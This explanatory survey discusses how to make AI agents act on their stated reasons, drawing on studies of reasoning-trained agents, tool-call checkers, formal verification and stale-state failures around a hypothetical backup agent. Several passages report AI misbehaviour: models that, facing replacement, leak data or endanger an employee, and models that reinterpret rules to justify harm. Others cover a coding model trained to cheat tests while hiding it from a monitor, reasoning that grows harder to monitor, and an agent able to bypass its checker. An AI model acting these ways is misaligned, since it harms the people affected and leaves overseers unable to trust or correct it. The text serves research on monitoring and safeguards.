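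Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran a better test for agents in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Their training conversations were all single-turn, but the test put the model in charge of a company's email. There it discovered that it might be replaced, and it could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. They trained one version of the model on conversations that included reasoning about the policy, as in the imitation stage of OpenAI's method. They trained another first on documents that discussed the policy and the reasons behind it, then on example conversations.

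| Model | Harmful actions before | After conversations with reasoning | After explanatory documents and conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Training agents to reason from a policy changed how they acted in cases outside the training set, but by very different amounts in the two models. The training worked better when it was preceded by an explanation of the policy. This advantage may not last with more training, since Qwen3-32B took almost no harmful actions with or without the explanation when it had many more example conversations.

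Explanations may help because a model can learn different lessons from the same examples. Li and colleagues first trained one copy of a small model on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, to affordability, and another copy on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same statements of those preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in areas like art and transport, and the second favoured more pro-American political positions.

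Another drawback of bare rules was that some models reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such misuse was 20% with bare rules, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% when the policy included the reasons for its rules. Comparing a model's conclusions with its commands would not catch this misuse, and would not have caught Mythos 5's claim that its target was simulated.

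*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compared training on examples of good conduct with and without explanations. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on cases like those in the test, in which an assistant turns down an unethical way of reaching its goal. This reduced the rate of harmful behavior only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the values behind the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. These explanations were in the visible reply because the researchers had turned off hidden reasoning.

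In another training set, a user described an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, without facing any such choice itself. Training on this set achieved the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth of the text, so training a model's judgment can change its actions, even though DelegationBench and similar tests found that the two often differ. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written statement of its values, the rate of harmful behavior was 19%.

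Training can also bring broad improvement without teaching reasons. In 2026, OpenAI rewarded beneficial traits in a model's behavior, and 44 of 53 evaluations improved, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models*. None of these results shows that the agent acts well because of the reasons it gives, but they are good evidence about its behavior, which may be all some builders need.

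### The danger of rewarding the text

When training rewards only results, a model gains nothing by making its reasoning look good, so the reasoning may reveal plans that its answers would hide. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warn in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that rewarding the reasoning itself could destroy this advantage. They cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning can keep misbehaving in ways that are harder to see. If the builder penalises the backup agent for writing "I'll delete it anyway", the agent may stop deleting the file, or it may just stop writing the sentence.

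Some risk remains even without direct rewards for reasoning. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look good can also affect the reasoning. However, Korbak and colleagues accept that supervising the reasoning might make models reason more safely, and that a large improvement in behavior could justify a small loss of visibility into that reasoning.

One reply is to teach the reasons without training on the reasoning text. In both of Li and colleagues' models, training on explanatory documents and then on conversations without reasoning worked better than training only on conversations with reasoning.

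Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, offer a different reply: reward the reasoning for how much it reveals about the output, without asking any monitor whether it looks good. The model writes several pieces of reasoning for the same prompt, each followed by an output. Leaving aside an adjustment for length, each pair earns

log *p*(output | its own reasoning) − log(average of *p*(output | each piece of reasoning))

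where *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the output. Suppose an integrity check is ambiguous, and the backup agent reads it once as a pass and once as a failure. If "delete" has a probability of 0.9 after the first reading and 0.1 after the second, the average is 0.5, and deleting after the first reading earns log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If "delete" has a probability of 0.9 after both, it earns nothing, however sensible the reasoning sounds.

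A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code, so the method penalises changes to the outputs that follow from a given piece of reasoning. It also focuses on the least informative reasoning. For an agent with short commands, though, always correctly deciding to keep the file earns nothing, while wavering and acting on each new conclusion earns something. A builder would therefore have to combine this reward with one for correct decisions.

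Anwar and colleagues tested the method on a programming model that they had trained to cheat on tests and hide this from a monitor. At first it cheated in 86.3% of its programs, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. After training with the method, it cheated in 26.6%, and the monitor caught 37.4%. The share of correct programs rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. After training that rewarded only longer reasoning, the monitor caught 3.9% of the cheating.

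The researchers then combined the reasoning of one version with the code-writing of the other. Most of the gain in correct programs came from the new reasoning, which the original model could already turn into correct code. This suggests that the written reasoning determined the program, and it is much stronger evidence of that than a closer match between reasoning and program would be. Results on harmful requests were weaker. The monitors predicted the model's behavior better, but tests that cut the reasoning short found no increase in its influence on the answer.

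In the driving study, rewarding reasoning for predicting the final answer left outputs slightly less consistent than imitation alone did, which is a reason for caution. The two rewards differ in detail, and the penalty on private codes may partly explain the different results. Anwar and colleagues leave it to later work to extend the method to agents that take many steps, and to test whether the gains survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion.

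Whichever reward the builder chooses, she should keep at least one test out of training. If she has rewarded the backup agent for matching its command to its conclusion, she can learn little from a high match rate afterwards. A test that swaps in reasoning from another night would still be informative.

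## Checking a proposed action against the reasons given for it

Training may make the backup agent less likely to conclude "keep" and then delete the file, but some mismatches will probably remain. The builder can catch some of them by putting a checker between the agent and its tools. The checker compares each command with the agent's reasons and lets the command through only if it fits those reasons.

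Checking can make an agent's actions depend on its stated reasons even when the acting model's choices don't. Karnik and colleagues tested a robot arm that completed about as many tasks when its reasoning was replaced with gibberish as when it used its own. If a checker had blocked every movement that didn't fit the written reasoning, the arm's behavior would have depended on that reasoning. A supervisor could then have predicted from the text what the arm would do, but she still couldn't have learned why the model proposed the movement.

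### Designing the check

Checking with ordinary code takes the least computation and gives the same result every time, but the reasons must be in a form the code can process. *VLM-DEWM* (2026) describes a factory-robot system in which the model must fill in four fields at each step: the action, the assumed facts, the expected result and a confidence level. Before the robot moves, the system compares the assumed facts with its record of where objects are.

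A language model can check free prose, but less reliably. *CoT-Factory* (2026), which generated missing reasoning for recorded agent runs, first had a language model check whole passages, but the model sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected the same passage. The paper then had a model split each passage into separate claims and plans, and checked each of these against the record of the run.

The errors a checker can catch also depend on its input. With only the reasons and the command, it can detect that "keep Monday's backup" doesn't fit a deletion. To detect that the agent misread the integrity check, it also needs the result of that check.

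Comparing text is enough when a command has a plain meaning, such as deleting a named file. A robot's command is a list of small movements, and nobody can tell by reading them whether they match "pick up the soup". The checker has to predict where the movements lead or use a model trained to score them. The trained checker in *Pre-VLA* (2026) scores a short series of movements in about 0.18 seconds. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026) describes another that compares movements with the user's instruction rather than with the robot's reasons.

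After a mismatch, the system can have the agent try again, block the command or ask a person. It also needs a rule for when the retries run out. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tests a checker for customer-service agents that sends a doubtful call back to the agent with an explanation. After two rounds, the next call runs unchecked. This keeps the agent from getting stuck and may be acceptable for changing a seat, but not for deleting a company's backups. *Agents as Software* (2026) recommends replanning only for mistakes that the agent can still recover from, and otherwise stopping, restarting or calling a person. These measures don't help if the agent can bypass the checker. The game-playing agent in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) could do so by calling the game directly.

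### Trying ten movements in a simulator

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, built a checker for a robot model that alternates between writing a plan and moving an arm. Suppose the task is to put the alphabet soup and the butter in a basket. The system then works as follows:

1. The model writes the whole plan, what it has done so far and what it has to do next, such as "pick up the soup".
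2. It generates ten different series of movements for that step.
3. Each series runs in its own copy of a simulator. The model needs the simulated camera images to choose each further movement, so it generates and simulates together until it signals that it is ready to plan again.
4. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI that can interpret images, receives the planned step, an image of the original scene and images of the predicted result. It judges whether the step succeeded.
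5. The robot carries out the first series that passes, without waiting for the rest.

If one series ends with the gripper holding the cream cheese, GPT-4o should reject it, and the robot never makes those movements.

The researchers tested the system on simulated household tasks, with 50 attempts at each task. The table gives the results for their largest training set.

| Test | Success without the checker | Success with the checker |
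|---|---|---|
| Ten familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| Same tasks, instructions reworded | 86% | 95% |
| Same tasks, objects described differently | 81% | 91% |
| Same tasks, other objects added or swapped | 91% | 98% |
| Same tasks, new background and camera angle | 25% | 45% |
| Thirteen new combinations of familiar skills | 38% | 53% |

The checker can only choose among the movements the model proposes. With the smallest training set, success on two new combinations was 18% without the checker and 16% with it. Even with the largest set, the checker raised success on the two tasks involving a milk carton only from 2% and 0% to 4%.

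A large set of candidates also gives the checker more chances to make a mistake. Suppose all ten series are bad, and GPT-4o wrongly passes 5% of bad results. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one bad series passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Wu and colleagues report that GPT-4o did make mistakes, especially when something blocked the view or when it had to judge whether the gripper was touching an object.

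The biggest limitation is that the whole test took place in simulation, with copies of the test environment serving as the predictor. When a series passed, the researchers set every copy to its final state and continued from there, so the prediction was always right. In effect, the robot had up to ten attempts at every step and kept the first one that GPT-4o approved. A real robot can't take back a dropped can of soup, so its results would probably be worse. The test also doesn't show how much the written plan contributed, because a judge that compared the same ten results with the user's instruction instead might have done as well.

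With ten candidates, the average computing time per step was 347 milliseconds, up from 147 with one. Some waits were much longer, since each GPT-4o query took 7 to 10 seconds. A physical robot would presumably have to stand still during each query.

### Prediction on a real robot

In *Verify2Act*, Eze and Crick (2026) tested a related method on a real robot arm that moved coloured blocks. A language model proposed three plans, and a world model, trained to predict how a scene changes, predicted the result of each. Another model then estimated whether each result met the user's goal. The method therefore checked plans against the goal, not against the robot's stated reasons.

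In 60 attempts across six tasks, the arm succeeded 83.3% of the time with the check and 53.3% without it. Filtering out bad plans could account for at most four of the 18 additional successes, because the language model already chose a correct plan in 93.3% of attempts without the check. The rest came from the arm fumbling less often while carrying out correct plans, although both versions used the same routines for grasping and placing. The check may have favoured plans that were easier to carry out, or the difference may partly be luck.

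With a weaker world model, the check was almost useless. In 38% of attempts, no plan had passed when the retries ran out, so the system ran an unapproved one. These plans succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 59% for approved ones. In a separate test on 42 scenes, the better world model ranked a correct plan first from raw camera images in 71.4% of cases, and the weaker one did so in 23.8%. Checking also lengthened each round of planning from 3.4 to 24 seconds.

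In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, the computer scientist Michael Fisher warns more generally about relying on such predictions. He argues that every probabilistic model of a real environment is wrong by an unknown amount, so the evidence it produces is weak.

### Proving that an agent chooses rightly given its beliefs

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, avoid this problem by proving only that the agent never deliberately chooses what it believes to be unsafe. They don't try to show that nothing bad will happen.

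Their agents are hand-written programs, not language models. The programmer specifies an agent's beliefs, goals and plans, including what the agent must believe before it acts on each plan. A car's cruise control, for instance, has a plan to accelerate towards the speed limit if it believes this is safe. The reasons are part of the program that selects the action, so there is no separate text for the action to contradict.

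A model checker, a program that explores every possible run of another program, then feeds the agent every combination of inputs. It even tried reports that the driver was braking and accelerating at once. For the cruise control, the researchers proved

□(A accelerate → B safe)

where □ means "at all times", A means that the agent performs an action and B means that it believes something. Whenever the car accelerates, it believes that it is a safe distance from the car in front.

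The proof leaves out several things:

- **Whether the belief is true.** Another part of the system calculates "safe", and the proof assumes that it does so correctly. If a faulty sensor reports a gap of 40 metres when the real gap is 10, the car may accelerate towards a collision without violating the theorem.
- **Whether the command works.** The agent can decide to brake when the brakes have failed.
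- **What everyone else does.** The car in front may behave in ways that nobody allowed for.
- **Whether the rule is a good one.** The model checker shows that the program obeys the formula, but a person had to choose the formula.

In another example, a robot searches a three-by-three grid for a buried person. The researchers proved that if the robot never believes it sees anyone, it will eventually believe that it has visited every square. To conclude that it will find the person, they also had to assume that its sensors are correct, that it is always in the square it believes it is in, and that the person stays still. If the person moves, the two might keep missing each other.

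Dennis and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that their guarantees are "about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects". Stating the assumptions also makes it possible to monitor them. In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) argue that a proof completed before deployment needs such monitoring, because nobody can establish facts about an environment before knowing which environment it will be. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies the idea to systems that contain a neural network. It calculates the least the rest of the system must assume about the network's outputs, then checks the outputs against that assumption as they arrive. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020) proposes watching for failed actions in agents written in the same language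 as the cruise control.

The method is also slow. For a program that led a group of satellites, checking one property across 3,333 states took over an hour. A large language model has far too many possible inputs to check this way. The backup agent's builder could still put a small program between the model and the delete tool, and prove that the program never allows a deletion unless it has a record of an intact newer copy. The proof would not cover the language model's reasoning.

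### GRACE and the therapy assistant

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the reasons in explicit rules, but lets any kind of agent choose the action. A moral module determines which types of action the rules permit. The agent, inside a decision-making module, picks an action that serves its goal. A guard then blocks the action if it doesn't belong to a permitted type. A moral advisor, who may be a person or a committee, reviews the system's behavior and corrects the rules.

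The agent can't get a bad action approved by writing a clever excuse, because the reasons come from the moral module. The guard confirms that the action fits those reasons, but not that the agent chose it because of them.

The researchers illustrate the design with a hypothetical therapy assistant that starts with two rules. It must protect private information and follow the patient's explicit wishes, and the wishes take priority. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Their location is private, so the moral module permits only actions that protect it. The agent can't send help without revealing the location, so it does nothing. The guard detects no leak of private information, so it allows this.

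Each module has worked as designed, but the patient gets no help. The moral advisor then objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The moral module adds a rule requiring such reports and ranks it above privacy.

Next, the patient sends a similar message but asks the assistant not to intervene. The new rule outranks privacy but isn't ranked against the patient's wishes, so the moral module permits the agent either to report the risk or to respect the request. The agent decides to call for help, and the guard could still stop it from dialling anything other than an emergency number. But the guard would also have accepted a decision to respect the request. The module that the others are supposed to constrain therefore decides the hardest moral question in the example.

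The rules also help only if some part of the system recognises that a message signals a risk of harm. Jahn and colleagues mention two early implementations but have not yet evaluated the full design, so nobody knows how often it would work.

### When the checker makes the agent's mistakes

The most obvious objection to all these designs is that the checker may be wrong in the same cases as the agent. The chance that a wrong action gets through is

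P(agent is wrong) × P(checker misses the error, given that the agent is wrong)

If an agent is wrong 10% of the time and its checker misses one error in ten, 1% of actions are wrong and get through. But if the misleading messages that cause the agent's errors also mislead the checker every time, the figure stays at 10%. A checker's score on someone else's examples is therefore a poor guide, and builders need to know its miss rate on their own agent's mistakes.

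An agent and its checker can make the same mistake because they rely on the same information. Ferrando and Malvone (2024) point out in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* that programs that monitor other systems usually assume perfect perception, an assumption that fails when sensors are faulty. If the backup agent and its checker both read a status file that wrongly reports "passed", replacing the checker with another company's model won't help. The checker needs a separate source of information, such as its own test of Thursday's copy.

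Whether the agent and its checker use the same model seems to matter less, at least for narrow questions. In *Think Before You Act*, GPT-4.1 solved 53.3% of airline-service tasks without a checker, 67.3% when it also served as the judge, and 68.0% to 72.0% when three other general-purpose models did. Claude Haiku 4.5 did about as well judging its own calls as it did with another general-purpose model judging them. The risk verifier of Tang and colleagues also helped, though it was the same model in a separate role. Using a different model doesn't guarantee different mistakes. *Think Before You Act* cites a study in which a judge of the type it mainly uses, which returns probabilities instead of text, made many of the same errors as ordinary language models.

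Much of the protection came from code that read dates, amounts and other facts from the tool records rather than relying on the agent's account of them. In a single run of each version with GPT-4.1, the success rate was 50% without a checker, 57.1% with only a model's answers to questions about each call, 68% with only the code, and 72% with both. These differences are uncertain because there were only 50 tasks.

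An improvement in the agent's results doesn't prove that the checker's verdicts were good. For one agent, gpt-oss-120b, sending calls back at random helped as much as sending back the ones the checker had flagged. Both raised the share of tasks it solved in all three runs from 32% to 42%, apparently because a second attempt helped regardless of why the call was sent back. For GPT-4.1, the real checker helped, but sending back every call made little difference. A builder should run the same comparison before concluding that the checker's verdicts are good.

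### When the plan itself is bad

A consistency check will also approve a bad plan that is carried out well. Wu and colleagues never check the robot's plan, so if the user requests soup and the robot plans to pick up the cream cheese, movements that grasp the cream cheese will pass. They argue that the plans are usually right and the movements are the weak point. With their smallest training set, the plans for familiar tasks were always correct. The backup agent's builder can't rely on this, because her agent may misread the integrity check before it plans anything.

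She can also have the reasons checked. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) argues that an agent should check whether its evidence supports each step of its reasoning before it acts. The comparisons used to measure the backup agent's errors could run before every deletion, checking the stated facts against the log, the conclusion against the rule, and the command against the conclusion.

Checking the predicted result against the user's goal, as Eze and Crick do, would catch the cream cheese error. It wouldn't catch an agent that frees disk space by deleting the only good backup, because the deletion achieves the stated goal. A check against policy can miss actions that don't match the user's request. *Think Before You Act* examines 101 incorrect calls, 42 of which passed every question drawn from the company's policy because those questions didn't cover what the customer had requested. The builder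 probably needs to check actions against both the goal and the policy.

Each added check can block good actions. The same researchers switched off one of their checks for the airline tasks because it flagged 26% of the hand-offs to a human in conversations that otherwise ended successfully.

Even without these additions, a consistency check gives some protection against bad plans, because it makes the agent follow its plan, which someone can read beforehand. In the therapy example, the rules show why the assistant did nothing, and the advisor can correct them by adding another rule, but the advisor reads them only after the patient has gone without help.

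## How agents act when the facts change after they have reasoned

Suppose Thursday's backup passes its integrity check at 2:00 and the drive holding it fails at 2:05. Even with all these checks in front of its delete tool, the backup agent could still delete Monday's backup at 2:06, because the record doesn't include the failure. To find out how an agent behaves in such cases, the builder has to change the facts after the agent has reasoned about them.

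### Time of check to time of use

MITRE's *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition* describes a flaw in which a program checks the state of something before using it, but the state can change in between in a way that invalidates the check. In ordinary software the gap is often a fraction of a second. A language-model agent may reason between the check and the action, which makes the gap much longer.

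*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025; not the 2026 paper with almost the same title) was the first study of the problem in language-model agents. It used 66 tasks, such as banking and travel planning, that needed at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, an earlier call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call relied on it being unchanged. In one set of tests, the two calls were an average of 1.7 seconds apart. Merging them into a single tool cut this to 0.07 seconds. With all the researchers' remedies combined, the share of runs containing such a gap fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to five. These percentages measure how often an error was possible, not how often the agent acted wrongly.

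### Two histories that differ in one event

To measure wrong actions, the builder can make two copies of the backup agent's record, both ending where the agent notes that Thursday's backup is intact, and add a different observation to each. One observation contains no news, and the other reports that the drive has failed. The copies are otherwise identical, so if the agent deletes Monday's backup equally often in both, it isn't responding to the failure.

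She again needs cases in which deletion is the right choice. She should also test harmless changes, such as an audit entry that updates the backup's record but leaves the backup intact. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and Yao, 2026) pairs harmless changes with harmful ones to test guards.

### The file-lock task

*Computation, Not Memory*, by Pedram Mouseli and Massieh Moayedi, uses such pairs in a small simulated file system with three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. The agent must archive every unlocked log file, never touch a locked one, and leave the report locked at the end. It has up to eight turns and issues one command per turn.

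The first message gives the lock status of every file. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file and names the file but not its new status. If a file started unlocked and has flipped once, the agent has to work out that it is now locked or use a turn to check. The full history of events stays in the prompt, and a simple program can always recover the correct answer from it.

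The researchers tested two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, with and without reasoning before each command. They also varied whether the prompt kept all the model's earlier reasoning, only the short notes from its replies, or only its past commands. A violation is an attempt to move or delete a locked file. The violation rate is the share of such attempts among all attempts that would have succeeded on an unlocked file.

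Qwen3-8B's violation rate was 1.4% to 2.3% with fresh reasoning, depending on what the prompt kept, and 22.8% without it. Qwen3.5-9B's rate was 3.4% to 4.8% with fresh reasoning and 15.2% without it. Qwen3-8B completed about 75% of its tasks with reasoning and 44% without, so the reasoning agents didn't lower their violation rates by doing less. Qwen3-8B checked locks more often when it didn't reason, even though its violation rate was higher.

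Keeping earlier reasoning in the prompt helped more in longer episodes. Over sixteen turns with seven flips, Qwen3-8B's violation rate was 28.5% without reasoning, 4.6% with only fresh reasoning, and 1.7% with both fresh reasoning and all the earlier reasoning.

However, these rates don't show how well the agent keeps up with change. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, it mostly failed to apply facts that were still true. Of its 112 violations on log files, 106 involved a file whose last stated value was "locked" and which nobody had flipped since.

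### Acting on an outdated note

For the paired test, the researchers found 150 points in each model's histories where the agent had correctly noted whether a file was locked and nothing had happened to that file since. They continued each history from that point with and without an announcement that the file had changed from locked to unlocked, or the reverse. The table shows how many times, out of 75, the agent tried to move the file when its notes stayed in the prompt.

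| Model | Noted as unlocked, still unlocked | Noted as unlocked, now locked | Noted as locked, still locked | Noted as locked, now unlocked | Update sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no fresh reasoning | 36 | 31 | 3 | 9 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B, fresh reasoning | 52 | 21 | 0 | 19 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no fresh reasoning | 33 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fresh reasoning | 40 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0.31 |

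Update sensitivity measures how much an agent's rate of attempts to move a file changes in the right direction, on average, when the file becomes locked or unlocked. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B tried to move the file in 5 fewer of 75 cases after it became locked and in 6 more after it became unlocked. These changes of 0.07 and 0.08 average 0.07. An agent that always moved unlocked files and never locked ones would score 1, but a perfectly careful agent could score lower because it might check the file first or deal with another one. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned, it checked the newly locked file in 36 of the 75 cases.

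When Qwen3-8B didn't reason, it tried to move the newly locked file in 31 cases if its prompt kept both its notes and its past commands, compared with 10 if the prompt kept only the commands. The notes helped as long as they were true. When a file was still locked, they reduced attempts to move it from 19 to 3.

With fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B still tried to move the newly locked file in 21 of 75 cases. One of the researchers read the reasoning in all 21 and found that the model had concluded each time that the file was unlocked. In every case the same file's lock status had also been flipped earlier, and in eleven the model wrote that it had been flipped "again". A consistency checker would have approved all 21 commands because each one matched the model's conclusion.

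The researchers then labelled each announcement with the command it followed, and told the model that each line was a separate event. In a new run of the test, this cut unsafe attempts from 26 to 13 and raised correct moves of newly unlocked files from 16 to 26. It didn't help when the model acted without reasoning, and it changed little for Qwen3.5-9B. Numbering or dating the events in an agent's record takes little effort, so it seems worth doing anyway. Reporting the new value would probably help more. The task withheld it so that the model had to work it out, but a real storage system can report that the drive has failed.

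### Swapping reasoning between the histories

The researchers also tested whether the fresh reasoning controlled the command. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file started out locked, had the model reason about each history, and then swapped the reasoning within each pair.

With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never tried to move the locked file in 114 pairs. With reasoning written for the unlocked version, it tried in 43 of them, although its history showed that the file was locked. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 41 of 104 pairs. Changing only the history changed whether the model tried to move the file in at most two pairs. As in the grid world, the models followed the reasoning over the facts in the prompt.

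In another set of pairs, someone had flipped the file's lock once since the start. Qwen3-8B tried to move the locked file in 4 of 122 pairs with its own reasoning and in 39 with the swapped reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, the swap raised the count only from 7 to 12 of 303 pairs. That model rarely moved the unlocked file even with its own reasoning, so swapping in that reasoning was unlikely to make it move the locked one.

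Correcting a single fact in finished reasoning had almost no effect on what the model did. When the researchers reversed only the explicit statements about whether the file was locked, the model's decision to move it changed in just one pair. In one edited example, the reasoning listed a file as unlocked but still ended with "don't touch", and the agent left the file alone. A supervisor who corrects a premise in the backup agent's reasoning should therefore have the agent reason again from that point, because it may otherwise carry out the old plan.

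### Reasoning again before each command

These results support having an agent reason again just before every important command and treat its earlier notes as outdated. Giving it the current facts without letting it reason is a poor substitute. When the researchers put an accurate table of every lock directly before the command, 32% of Qwen3-8B's attempts without reasoning were violations, compared with 6% when it reasoned without the table. The table also made it attempt more moves, so violations rose from 21 to 32 in 400 decisions.

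Larger models can handle far more than three flips, but they also have limits. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models logs of 2,048 warehouse or software-release operations and asked about the current state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although nine of Opus's replies ran out of space. Both answered all 40 correctly when given a summary of the current state instead of the log. It therefore seems safer for a long-running agent to have ordinary code maintain the current state and the model reason from it.

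An old value can also mislead a model that has the new one. In Guo and colleagues' tests of a small Qwen model, moving a mention of an old value closer to the question raised the share of answers that used it from 14.8% to 36.7%, even though the text marked the value as outdated. *STALE* (2026) describes a similar failure in an agent's long-term memory. The agent recognised that a user had moved from Seattle to Austin, but when asked a question that assumed the user still lived in Seattle, it gave advice about Seattle.

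When an agent reasons again, it can only use what is in the record. The file system reported every flip, but nobody reported the drive failure, so the backup agent would also have to check Thursday's copy again. In *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026), each check uses one of the agent's limited steps, so the agent checks only the belief it has most reason to doubt, and only if the doubt is large enough.

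### Changes that nobody announces

Unannounced changes are harder to test. If an agent books an appointment at a clinic's old address, it may have trusted an outdated page. But the address may also have changed before the agent ever saw the page, in which case the agent never held a belief that went out of date. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, built a system for ruling out such explanations:

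1. The application shows the page with the old value, and the test program separately records the screen that reached the model.
2. Only then can the change happen. It happens once, at the agent's next suitable request.
3. Before any model takes the test, scripted runs confirm that the task can still be completed and that a script with the targeted weakness fails.
4. After each run, the system first checks that the events happened in the right order and that the model received what it was supposed to. Only then does it score the result, using the application's final record rather than the agent's report.

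Even if the model received a screen, it may not have taken in what the screen showed. The backup agent's builder can partly address this by requiring the agent to write down the facts it assumes, as she already does to measure mismatches.

In the clinic task, the location of a session changed after Claude Opus 5 had seen it. With no further information at the confirmation step, Opus succeeded in 0 of 16 cases. With a reminder to verify and a link to the source, it succeeded in 2 and followed the link only once. When the confirmation step showed the current location, Opus succeeded in 15.

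In an insurance task, the agent had to approve a claim after the policy's limit had changed. Opus 5 looked up the policy again without prompting and succeeded in all ten cases. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in only one case, but when the approval step showed the current policy, it succeeded in nine. That gain was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for all twelve tests. With the same change to the approval step, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went from no successes to five.

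Differences in the instructions probably explain part of why Opus 5 had opposite results on the insurance and clinic tasks. The insurance instructions mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval, which hints that the policy might change, while the clinic instructions gave no such hint. The backup agent's instructions could likewise require that Thursday's copy be intact "at the moment of deletion". In the clinic task, however, showing the current value at the point of decision worked much better than a reminder, and builders can often arrange this.

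The checks on the tests are imperfect. When another AI agent deliberately corrupted 39 test records, Kadu and colleagues' system caught 25 and accepted 12 as clean, although the researchers dispute some of the expected verdicts. Simple log checks caught four.

### Changes while the agent is thinking

The facts can also change while an agent is reasoning again or looking again. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) studied this in agents that operate a computer screen. They distinguish four times within one step: when the world changes, when an observation becomes available to the agent, when the agent's decision becomes final, and when the application receives the action.

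An agent can fail in several ways with the same response time. It may miss a change that disappears before the agent looks, or act on an old screenshot when a newer one has arrived. Its action may be right when the decision becomes final but wrong on arrival, or may arrive too late. In two of the researchers' runs, the agent tried to click a notification, and each click arrived 400 milliseconds after the last screenshot. In one run, the notification disappeared after the decision, so faster delivery would have helped. In the other, it disappeared before the decision but was still visible in the latest screenshot, so the agent needed a more recent screenshot.

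Chen and Wang ran each task under three conditions. In Paused, the task waits while the agent thinks. In Replay, the agent sees the screen change as it would in real use, but an action that was right at the start still counts as correct. In Live, the action has to be right when it arrives. An agent that does well in Replay and badly in Live can evidently handle a changing screen, and fails because its action has gone out of date.

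The five tasks were clicking a notification before it disappears, clicking a moving balloon, typing a security code that expires, clicking a button that a banner pushes down the page, and following a trading signal that reverses. On the notification task, an agent using Qwen3.8-27B succeeded every time in Paused and Replay but never in Live, because it took 5.3 seconds to act and the notification lasted only 4 seconds. Its success rate also fell from 100% to 0% on a fast-moving balloon and the trading signal, even though its actions arrived before the deadline.

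The researchers then compared three ways for the agent to respond when the facts change while it is thinking. It could keep its original action, start again from a new screenshot, or keep the action but update the click position or code just before committing. The table shows successes in 100 Live trials with Qwen3.8-27B.

| What changed | Keep | Start again | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 1 pixel per second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
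| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Security code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Banner moves the button once | 0 | not reported | 100 |

When the balloon moved at 2 pixels per second, the agent's original click was certain to hit it, but reasoning again added so much delay that the new click was certain to miss. Reasoning again before every command therefore makes sense only when the facts change slowly compared with the time the reasoning takes.

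Updating took about a thousandth of a second, but it relied on code written for each task, such as code that locates the balloon. So the perfect scores show how much a fresh observation helps, without showing that agents can generally revise their own actions this well. The agent also has to decide again when the whole action, and not just a detail, has become wrong, such as when the trading signal changes from "buy" to "sell".

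The failed drive is more like the trading signal than the balloon, because Monday's backup is still where it was but the agent should no longer delete it. Since a failed drive usually stays failed, the agent has time to reconsider if it learns of the failure before it issues the call. If the drive fails after the call, only a guard that checks Thursday's copy as the deletion runs can save Monday's backup.

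## Enforcing the conditions of a decision when it is carried out

To build such a guard, the backup agent's builder has to turn the agent's reasons into conditions that a program can test. The decision to delete Monday's backup depends on the reasons the agent gave and on a few facts it took for granted.

| What the decision rests on | A condition that a program can test |
|---|---|
| The disk is nearly full | Less than 10% of the disk is free |
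| Thursday's copy can replace Monday's | Thursday's copy is newer, and its contents match the checksum stored with it |
| The rule allows the deletion | The rule now in force allows it |
| Monday's file is the one the agent looked at (unstated) | Nobody has replaced the file since |
| Nobody is using Monday's file (unstated) | No restore job is reading it |

A checksum is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents, so damage to the file almost always changes the code.

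Some of these conditions matter more than others. If someone has freed space since the agent looked, deleting Monday's backup is unnecessary but probably harmless. But if Thursday's copy is damaged, deleting Monday's destroys the only good backup.

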